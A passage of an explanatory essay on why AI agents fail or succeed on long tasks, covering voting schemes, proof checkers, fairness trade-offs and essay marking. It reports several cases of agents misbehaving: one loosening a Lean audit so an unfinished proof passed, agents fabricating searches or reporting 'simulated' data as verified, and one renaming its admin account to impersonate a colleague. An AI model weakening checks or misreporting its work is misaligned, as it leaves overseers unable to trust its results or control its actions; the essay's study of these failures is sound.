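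Ord had raised this possibility in May 2025, and there is good evidence that real tasks are mixed in this way. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on a third of the two-hour tasks and always failed on another third. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites another example from τ-bench, where GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have completed about 2% on all eight.

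A mixture of easier and harder tasks would also explain why k has hardly changed. If the curve's shape comes largely from the range of difficulty among METR's tasks, a better model would stretch the curve without changing k. People's lower k is consistent with this, because METR's human data mix people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. This account is only plausible, and the mixture may hide some real improvement within a task. To find out, researchers would have to record when individual attempts went irretrievably wrong.

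If an agent really becomes more reliable as it works, a long run that has gone well so far deserves more trust for that reason. If the effect instead comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, early success mainly shows that the task was one of the easy ones. Users who could recognise those tasks in advance, and gave the agent only those, would get a success rate far above the average, while other users would get the average.

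### Ten models and 23,392 runs

Khanal and colleagues claim the opposite, that reliability decays faster than a constant error rate would predict. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. Ten open models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, tried each task three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in total. Stronger open models have since come out, but the comparison between task lengths still holds for these ten.

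The main set-up was a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. Average success on a single attempt was 76.3% for the shortest tasks, 59.8% for the next group, 50.5% for the next and 52.1% for the longest. The slight rise in the longest group is hard to reconcile with accelerating decay. Six of the ten models did better on the longest tasks than on those in the next-longest group.

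To support their claim, Khanal and colleagues compare two models' success rates with those predicted by a constant error rate, assuming that each group of tasks has twice as many steps as the one before. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of the shortest tasks, so its predicted rate for the second group was 28.6%, but its measured rate was 12.1%. Qwen3 30B's predicted rate for the third group was 33%, and its measured rate was 22.2%. The table applies the same calculation to every group, with the predicted rate first in each cell and the measured rate second.

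| Model | 5–30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 58%, 60% | 34%, 51% | 11%, 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57%, 48% | 33%, 22% | 11%, 34% |
| Mistral Nemo | 29%, 12% | 8%, 12% | 1%, 8% |

On average, the models beat the prediction in every group, and by a wide margin in the last. All ten beat it on the longest tasks, including the two chosen as evidence. The averages therefore contradict the claim of faster-than-exponential decay, though success rates did fall from the shortest tasks to the next group, severely for some models. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a steep early fall followed by a levelling off.

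Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed acceleration to agents that tend to persist in a mistake once they make it. But in the formula they compare against, a single mistake already means failure, so persisting in it cannot make the result worse. If anything, clustered errors make average success fall more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts.

Their breakdown by kind of work is more useful. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 for web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length, because a program can read and convert a file at once. Human time is a convenient measure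 of task length, but an agent's chance of going wrong depends on what it has to do.

The models' ranking also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air was the best of the ten on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, at least 13 percentage points behind DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. A buyer who tested only on five-minute tasks would therefore have picked the wrong model for tasks that take an afternoon. The second set-up gave each agent a notepad for recording what it had learned. For all ten models, the notepad either lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or made no difference. The researchers' explanation, from a smaller trial run, was that keeping notes used up steps that the stronger models needed for the work itself.

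## Checking and correcting errors along the way

Long tasks would be hopeless if every mistake went uncorrected, but an agent, or the software around it, can catch some of them. Early computers posed a similar problem because they contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which might fail. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a reliable machine can be built from unreliable parts, provided that each part fails rarely enough.

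### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Suppose that every component gives a wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. Without correction, the errors accumulate, and a component that has to remember a signal ends up as likely to hold the wrong one as the right one. Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a calculation and pass their results to a component that outputs the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the majority output is wrong with probability

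η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. The rest of the formula allows for the voting component itself failing. If ε is 1% and the copies are wrong 10% of the time, one vote cuts the error to 3.7%. Feeding three such results into another vote cuts it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it to about 1.03% but no lower.

If ε is 1/6 or more, each round instead moves the error towards 50%, and the output becomes useless. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for any formula built from components with three inputs.

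Von Neumann calculated that if everything is tripled at each step, a computation 160 steps deep would need more components than there are electrons in the universe. His better design sends every signal along a bundle of wires and reads it as "yes" if at least 93% of them are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, another stage takes votes among randomly mixed wires, which pushes the bundle back towards having all or none of its wires active. This works only if components fail less than 1.07% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a faulty result in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 does so about three times in ten billion. Even so, a computer with 2,500 tubes would have needed about 14,000 wires in place of each single wire to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical at the time.

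The random mixing matters because the calculation assumes that failures are independent. Without it, a faulty signal can keep returning to the same components, allowing errors to persist. Language models have a similar weakness, since they often repeat an error when asked again.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to language models. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In the Apple study, the accuracy of models that wrote out the whole solution collapsed at around eight disks.

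MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next call. The input leaves out all earlier moves, so it stays short however long the task is. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the researchers added disks.

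The system asks for each move several times and counts identical answers as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose that the model is right with probability p and that all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. It follows that the chance of getting all s moves right is

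P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with a model that gets 99% of single moves right.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long at the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Because nearly all the votes agree, reaching a lead of four takes only slightly more than four votes per move on average.

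A less accurate model needs more votes. At 90% accuracy per move, a model needs a lead of nine votes, or about 11 votes per move, to have a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle. At 60%, it needs a lead of 46, or about 230 votes per move. At 50%, no lead is enough, because the wrong answer is as likely to win as the right one.

Giving each call a single move also makes voting affordable. If each call produced many moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them. By the researchers' formula, at 99% accuracy per move, giving each call 1,000 moves would cost over 10,000 times as much in total as giving each call one.

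MAKER also discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before counting votes. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about 10% of answers over about 700 tokens, often because the model had started reasoning in circles. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The benefit came from removing correlated errors. If errors had been independent, at most one or two of the million moves should have had two wrong answers in the first two votes. There were many more when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when it discarded both kinds.

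For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and required a lead of three votes to settle each move. Every move was correct. Most needed only three votes, though one took 18 rounds. A single run does not show how often MAKER would succeed, but this one rules out the claim that a language model must eventually go wrong on a long task.

The result is narrow, however, because the researchers supplied the strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to apply it, and they knew in advance how to divide the puzzle into equal steps. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes MAKER as executing a known plan. The researchers report promising early experiments in which agents voted on how to split up a multiplication, but whether most valuable work can be divided this way is an open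 question. Lawsen's test had also shown that a model can solve the same puzzle by writing a few lines of code.

### When the wrong answer wins the vote

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes making business software reliable by voting, states the usual conditions for this to work: attempts err independently, each is right more than half the time, and wrong attempts do not converge on the same answer.

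The second condition is stricter than necessary when the third holds. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and four different wrong answers 15% of the time each, the right answer still tends to win the vote. But if the other 60% of its answers are all the same, voting makes the result less accurate. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, while voting until one answer leads by three is right 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten is right less than 2% of the time.

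Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, state the limit more generally. Some failures have a cause that all attempts share, and extra attempts cannot push the error rate below the rate of these failures. For a model to have even a 50% chance of finishing a million-move puzzle, shared failures would have to occur on fewer than one move in 1.5 million.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where shared failures are common. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers sit at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers of each colour, far fewer than the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. The researchers again supplied the strategy and made a separate call for each move. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never erred on most moves,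 but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, there were a few moves it got wrong more than half the time. The same happened to GPT-5.2 with 15.

On its hardest moves, o4-mini usually chose the right move but left out one checker from a long run of identical ones when writing the new row. GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the models rather than in particular moves, and that voting among different models might work better than voting among copies of one. The researchers did not test this.

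Their remedy, also called LEAD, first asks the model for the next move n times. If all the answers agree, the system accepts the move. If they differ, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any attempt that contradicts a move it has already accepted, then takes a vote on the move in question, which the winner must lead by three votes.

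This helps because a move can be easier to get right as part of a sequence. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. The table shows what share of 50 attempts solved the whole puzzle.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
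|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2's success jumps up and down as the puzzle grows, because success depends on whether a puzzle of that size contains a move the model consistently gets wrong. A low average error rate per step is therefore weak evidence that a model will complete a long task if its errors are concentrated in a few steps.

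LEAD does not always do better than plain voting. With Qwen3, a Chinese model, and 14 checkers of each colour, LEAD succeeded 84% of the time and plain voting 100%. LEAD can also use far more tokens. On the largest puzzle, GPT-5.2 used about 43 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with two million with voting. For that puzzle the researchers had to raise the number of initial answers to 70, because 17 answers too often agreed on the same wrong move. All these models have successors, for which fewer or different steps may be hard.

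### Checking instead of voting

If a verifier rejects every wrong answer, the model needs to produce the right one only occasionally, whereas voting requires the right answer to be the most common one. A model that gets each step right in 10% of independent attempts would need ten attempts per step on average. With a limit of 175 attempts per step, it would have about a 99% chance of completing a million steps.

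In Checkers Jumping, even a simple program that counted the checkers would have caught the rows that were one checker too short or too long, however many votes they received. Pushkin and Abbé ruled out such tools because they wanted to test the models' own abilities.

Models are less dependable at checking their own work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a 2025 comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7%. The suggested explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, and the survey warns that self-correction could get worse as models improve. Even so, the strongest model would have been wrong about 5% of the time after checking, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5, assuming neither model changed right answers to wrong ones.

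### Proof checkers

Mathematics has an almost perfect verifier. A proof in Lean derives a precisely stated theorem from a few axioms by fixed rules of inference. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains why users need not trust most of the software involved. Elaborate programs, now including language models, help construct the proof, but a much smaller program called the *kernel* checks every step. If those programs produce an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof.

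The chance that an accepted proof is wrong therefore does not grow with its length as LeCun's formula predicts. A model may fail thousands of times while writing a proof, but the failures do not reach the final version. This is why mathematicians could trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis so quickly, although nobody could have read it all. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports on a project that used AI to verify software and chip designs without any person reviewing the proofs. People only had to check whether the kernel had accepted the proof and whether the statement was the intended one.

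It can be hard to check that a formal statement matches its intended meaning. If someone defines multiplication wrongly in Lean, the kernel will correctly check theorems about the wrong operation. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in algebra, notes that Lean does not protect against misleading statements written by users or AI tools.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents worked on translating a hard theorem from the theory of quantum computing into Lean. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", so the project ran an automatic audit that listed every axiom and gap on which each main theorem relied. An agent once loosened the audit's list of permitted axioms to let an unfinished proof through. A further check found the change 14 minutes later, and the project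 restored the list and filled the gap. The audit cannot catch an unproved assumption in the theorem's statement, though. A theorem that begins "if X is true" passes even when nobody has proved X, so someone has to read the statement.

The kernel can also contain mistakes. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a fault in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement three days later, and the developers issued a fix within an hour of his report. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) add that a separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this fault, although Kumar had found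 a different one in it, and a single proof could have exploited both. Six days before that release, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean accepting a very short proof of the theorem that exploited a flaw in how Lean handled pieces of text.

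None of this gives much reason to doubt an ordinary proof, because someone has to look for such a fault and build a proof around it. Lean's official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends extra checks when a proof might be a deliberate attempt to mislead. AI-written proofs probably deserve those checks, because if developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, they also reward it for exploiting a fault in Lean. Running several independent checkers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis, makes such faults much harder to exploit.

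### Evidence that agents ignored

Most work has no kernel to check each step. An agent that researches a question or runs an errand has to notice its mistakes from whatever it happens to see along the way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on web research and similar questions, to find where the errors began and whether anything in the record contradicted them.

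In the runs where the researchers could measure when the error occurred, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible much later. The most common causes were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as an agent reporting a search it had not carried out.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence, and usually none mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

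Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged one in 29 runs, and some response, usually a new plan or another try, followed in 34. None fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but not the false belief behind it, so the agents ran into the same trouble again.

These runs all failed, so the figures do not measure how often agents recover. Duan and colleagues also studied successful runs and found that agents recovered from about half their errors. In the analysis of failed runs, Claude read each run and filled in a standard record, and no person has checked a sample of its judgements. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mark 59% of the time, and when the two differed, Claude's choice was usually earlier. This is reasonable support for the finding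 that errors start early, but the exact percentages could change.

The researchers also asked Claude which safeguards could have caught each error. A separate judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught it in 74% of runs. Returning the agents to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. Nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place, so these figures are estimates of what might work.

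Some failures were unrelated to the agents' judgement. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter at the model provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's name, because the account was part of the company's system, not the agent's memory.

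Restoring an agent can cause new damage. If it made a payment just before the failure, it may make the payment again. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a unique code to each request, so that the recipient can ignore a duplicate. But a language model may write the request differently the second time, and then the codes may not match. None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so the study does not estimate how often such accidents happen.

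LeCun's formula does apply to irreversible actions, but they may be a small part of the task. If an agent takes 1,000 steps, ten of which cannot be undone, and has a 1% chance of getting each of those ten wrong, it has about a 90% chance of getting all ten right. Checking before acting can raise that chance. MAKER votes before each move, and an agent could do the same before sending an email or a payment, or wait for a person to approve it. Voting would not help if every attempt relied on the same false information, such as a wrong account number in the agent's notes.

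### Losing information between agents

MAKER can divide its task among a million calls because the position of 20 disks fits in a few lines, and those lines contain everything the next call needs. The state of research or office work can rarely be recorded so briefly and completely, so an agent that hands work to another has to summarise what it knows and may leave out something important.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) uses records of agents doing research to estimate how many findings are lost when agents report to a coordinator. When a web search returned a single result, the agent used it in its next message 57% of the time, which the paper treats as the share of findings that survive one summary. From 1,012 records of agents working in teams, it also estimates that about one in 16 sets of instructions leads to work that misses the point. Together, these estimates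 imply that a team with one layer of agents reporting to a coordinator would deliver about 54% of the findings that a single agent would, and a team with two layers about 29%.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since an agent may ignore a search result because it is useless, and its next message after a search is not a report to a coordinator. The paper also identifies a benefit of dividing the work. If 20 agents split 400 findings evenly, the coordinator reads 20 reports instead of 400 items, so fewer errors enter the one record that lasts for the whole task. This is valuable if, as Wang and colleagues found, false beliefs tend to enter early and stay.

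A single agent also gets worse as its record grows. Anchan and Sen weigh this against the loss at each handover to a fresh agent, using the example of an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. In their illustration, which uses plausible rather than measured numbers, the chance of an error on a transaction rises from about 1% at first to 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th, and each handover adds a loss of about 2%. A single agent would then get through 20 transactions without error 57% of the time, compared with 71% for a chain of agents handling five each. With 100 transactions, the single agent would almost never succeed, while the chain would succeed about 16% of the time.

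They also point out that theorems showing a single agent to be at least as good as a team assume that it uses a long record as well as a short one. In a ledger test with a real model, they measured how fast a single agent deteriorated and how much each handover reduced performance, and predicted from these that the chain would do better beyond about ten transactions. It did better at 20, 50 and 100, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They did not test ledgers of fewer than 20 transactions, where the single agent might have done better.

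## Tasks without an agreed or timely test of success

A program can immediately check an agent's total for a ledger, but much other work has no such test. When a laboratory chooses which of two proteins to study, one choice may well be better, but nobody may know which for years. When a court wants a risk score that treats two groups of defendants fairly, there may be no right answer, because people define fairness differently and no score can satisfy every definition. A better AI system could choose the right protein more often, but it could not settle the court's question, which requires a decision about what fairness means.

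### When the verdict takes a year

Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding, rewards good attempts at a task, so it needs a way to judge each attempt. A program that judges one attempt per second can judge 86,400 in a day. If the attempt is a research plan that takes a team a year to carry out, the developer gets one result per team per year.

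Each of those slow results is also less informative, because a good plan can fail through bad luck. If well-chosen projects succeeded 30% of the time and badly chosen ones 20%, a study would need about 290 finished projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

When a plan's results would take too long to arrive, developers can use a quicker judgment instead, such as a researcher's opinion of the plan. Training then rewards plans the researcher likes, including some that only read well. The harm depends on how closely these opinions match the eventual results, which no one can measure until the results arrive.

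Correction has a similar problem. With a perfect verifier, a model that is right on only 10% of its attempts can keep trying until one passes. Suppose that the verifier is instead a hurried reader who accepts every good answer but also accepts a share f of the bad ones. The share of accepted answers that are good is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f)

If f, the share of bad answers that a reader accepts, is 10%, then 53% of the accepted answers are good. If f is 30%, 27% are good. More attempts do not raise this share, because the mixture of good and bad accepted answers stays the same. A second reader who independently accepted 10% of the bad answers would raise the share from 53% to 92%, but two readers trained in the same field may well miss the same flaws.

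A developer could partly avoid the delay by testing a model on old research. The model would choose among proposals from 2020 without access to anything written since, and the developer would compare its choices with what happened. This would give results in seconds instead of years. But the record covers only the projects that somebody pursued, and a project may have succeeded because it had more money, not because it was the better idea.

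### METR's judgement tasks

METR's original tasks avoided this difficulty because a program could mark all of them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) describes the work that such tasks leave out, where it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Lee adds that employers struggle to judge human workers in the same situations.

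Long tasks are expensive to measure even when their results can be checked. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take the work.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that require kinds of judgement important for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

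Accounts of the design task differ slightly. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the AI designs useful. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, they judged none good enough to use, which is a milder claim because a design can be a useful starting point without being ready. Both report that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The rating for Opus 5.5 is compatible with the employees' judgments if METR's bar was lower than its standard for tests it would actually run, but it is hard to reconcile with Faisal's summary line that no model cleared the bar.

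The philosophy result is harder to interpret because the quality of an argument can only be judged by people's opinions. A model could fall short because it misses flaws in the arguments, or because its taste differs from the judges'. This is less of a problem for the design task, because METR's staff are the people who would use the tests. Their opinion is still a forecast, though, because nobody knows how informative a test is until someone has built and run it.

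Both results nevertheless point to a current limit. METR's staff design tests that METR uses, and people scored the arguments better than the models did. If people can do a task with the information available, missing information cannot explain why a model does it worse. METR's staff may know things about their own needs that the models didn't, but they could write those down for the models.

### Is the gap closing?

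Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is real progress. But it doesn't show whether judgement is catching up with checkable work, because ratings like these cannot be converted into a doubling time and compared with METR's time horizons. The update contains only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

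Other evidence suggests that judgement is not catching up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Like UK AISI, it points to how easily programs can check answers in these fields, and it says that work without such checks may not have accelerated as much.

Ease of checking does not fully explain OpenAI's internal figures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the estimated success rates for August to October 2026 as 69% on communication tasks, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. If ease of checking were all that mattered, one would expect the reverse order, because a program can test infrastructure code but not a memo. The simplest explanation may be that memos are easier to write, but the AI classifier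 that judged success may also pass a mediocre memo more readily than code that crashes. TechRadar also reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of checkability from that of training on similar tasks. METR has speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode, a coding test, than on its own earlier tasks because MirrorCode has precise, checkable specifications, or because AI companies already train on similar problems. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because companies tend to train on what they can check. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, tested several explanations of why agents are so much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support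 for any of them. Its author attributes these results mostly to the data and the method. METR's older tasks were also poorly suited to testing the effect of checkability, because all of them were checkable.

AI's judgement is most likely improving, but more slowly than its performance on work that can be checked. Better judgement will not make every choice of research project correct, because some projects fail for reasons that nobody could have known at the start. Those errors cannot be avoided until the evidence arrives.

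### When measures of fairness conflict

Waiting for more evidence does not help when people disagree about what counts as success. The best-understood example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. These figures were correct, as were those that Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, gave in reply. Northpointe argued that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that rating reoffended.

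That year the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two sides could not both be satisfied. Her result connects four quantities:

- b is the *base rate*, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or *precision*, is the share of the people a score flags as high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate or miss rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
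- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

For any group,

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. The score correctly flags a share b × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags per correct one, gives the share it flags wrongly. Dividing that share by 1 − b, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

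Suppose a score has a precision of 0.8 and misses 30% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 2,000 people. Half of the people in one group reoffend, and a fifth of those in the other do.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders whom the score flags | 700 | 280 |
| Others whom the score flags | 175 | 70 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
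| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the score is equally precise for both. The designers could instead set the false-positive rate at 10% in both groups and keep the miss rate at 30%. The precision would then be 87.5% in the first group and about 64% in the second, so a flag would be much weaker evidence against a member of the second group. When base rates differ, a score cannot have the same precision, false-positive rate and miss rate for both groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

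Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that state a probability. Suppose that the score is calibrated in each group, as a good weather forecaster is. The average score in a group then equals its base rate b. Let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. It follows that b = bx + (1 − b)y, or

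y = (1 − x) × b/(1 − b)

x and y can be the same in two groups with different base rates only if x is 1 and y is 0, which would require the score to be certain about every person and always right.

A more accurate score reduces the conflict. With a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the false-positive rates in the example would be 5% and 1.25%. But the conflict will not disappear, because some of the error in predicting people's lives looks irreducible. A panel of judges sorting the same defendants would face the same conflict.

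People can still choose which measure to equalise, and a system can then meet that standard as reliably as its accuracy allows. They can also change what the score is used for, since a false flag does less harm if it leads to an offer of help than if it leads to jail. The conflict would disappear if the groups' reoffending rates became equal. Data on reoffending usually record arrests or charges, so some of the measured difference between groups may reflect where police look. Better records would remove the conflict only if the true rates turned out to be the same.

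### Questions with a false premise

A question that assumes something false has no defensible answer, unlike the choice between definitions of fairness, which has several. Software that rates the "criminality" of a face, for example, assumes that people have such a trait and that it shows in their features. Raji and colleagues classed this task as conceptually impossible. Neither more photographs nor a better model would help.

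A high test score can hide the lack of a real test of success. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a program could distinguish photographs of convicted criminals from photographs of other men with nearly 90% accuracy. The criminals' pictures were identity photographs from the police, and the others came from the internet. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the men in the second set seemed to be smiling slightly, so the program may have learned to detect smiles. Its score measured how well it sorted those two sets of photographs, and there was no fact about each man's "criminality" to check its answers against.

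Changing a question can make its answer checkable. For example, "Will the police arrest this man within two years?" has a true answer that everyone can eventually learn. Answering it in advance is an ordinary forecasting problem, with its own irreducible error.

A system should reject a request for a criminality score, and it can do so every time. Models still often accept false premises, as they did in *PhantomBench* when asked what an invented term meant. Their willingness to answer such questions is a current limit, but no improvement will let them produce a correct criminality score.

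### Marking essays

Many tasks are slow or costly to test, and people also disagree about what counts as success. Two examiners may give the same essay different marks because one was tired, or because one values originality and the other values clear structure. Rest and a second reading would reduce the effect of tiredness but would not settle whether originality matters more than structure.

If seven in ten examiners would pass an essay and three would fail it, no marker, human or machine, can agree with a randomly chosen examiner more than 70% of the time. This limit is similar to the one on predicting a coin toss, except that more information about the essay does not raise it.

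The limit is higher than the agreement between examiners may suggest. Suppose that an examiner's mark is the sum of a part that all examiners share and an independent personal part, and that any two examiners' marks have a correlation of 0.6. A system that always gave exactly the shared part would have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with any one examiner and about 0.94 with the average of five. An AI that marks "as consistently as a human" has therefore not necessarily reached the limit.

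If an exam board defines the right mark for an essay as the average given by a large panel using a written mark scheme, there is a fact about which mark is right. Finding it takes a lot of work, but a better system could predict it more closely, so any remaining error would mostly be a limit of current systems. However, the board would then be asking what these examiners would say instead of how good the essay is, and the answers can differ. If the examiners all overrate long essays, a system that matches their marks perfectly will overrate them too.

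Nobody can show that one weighting of originality against structure is correct, so a better model cannot discover it. Judging METR's philosophical arguments probably involves the same mixture of agreed and disputed standards. A model can learn to notice a missing premise that any careful reader would notice, but it has no agreed score to match where careful readers still disagree about which argument is better.

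## Tasks with an opponent

Spam filters, fraud detectors and agents that read strangers' emails face people who try to make them fail. Their success rate on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to their reliability.

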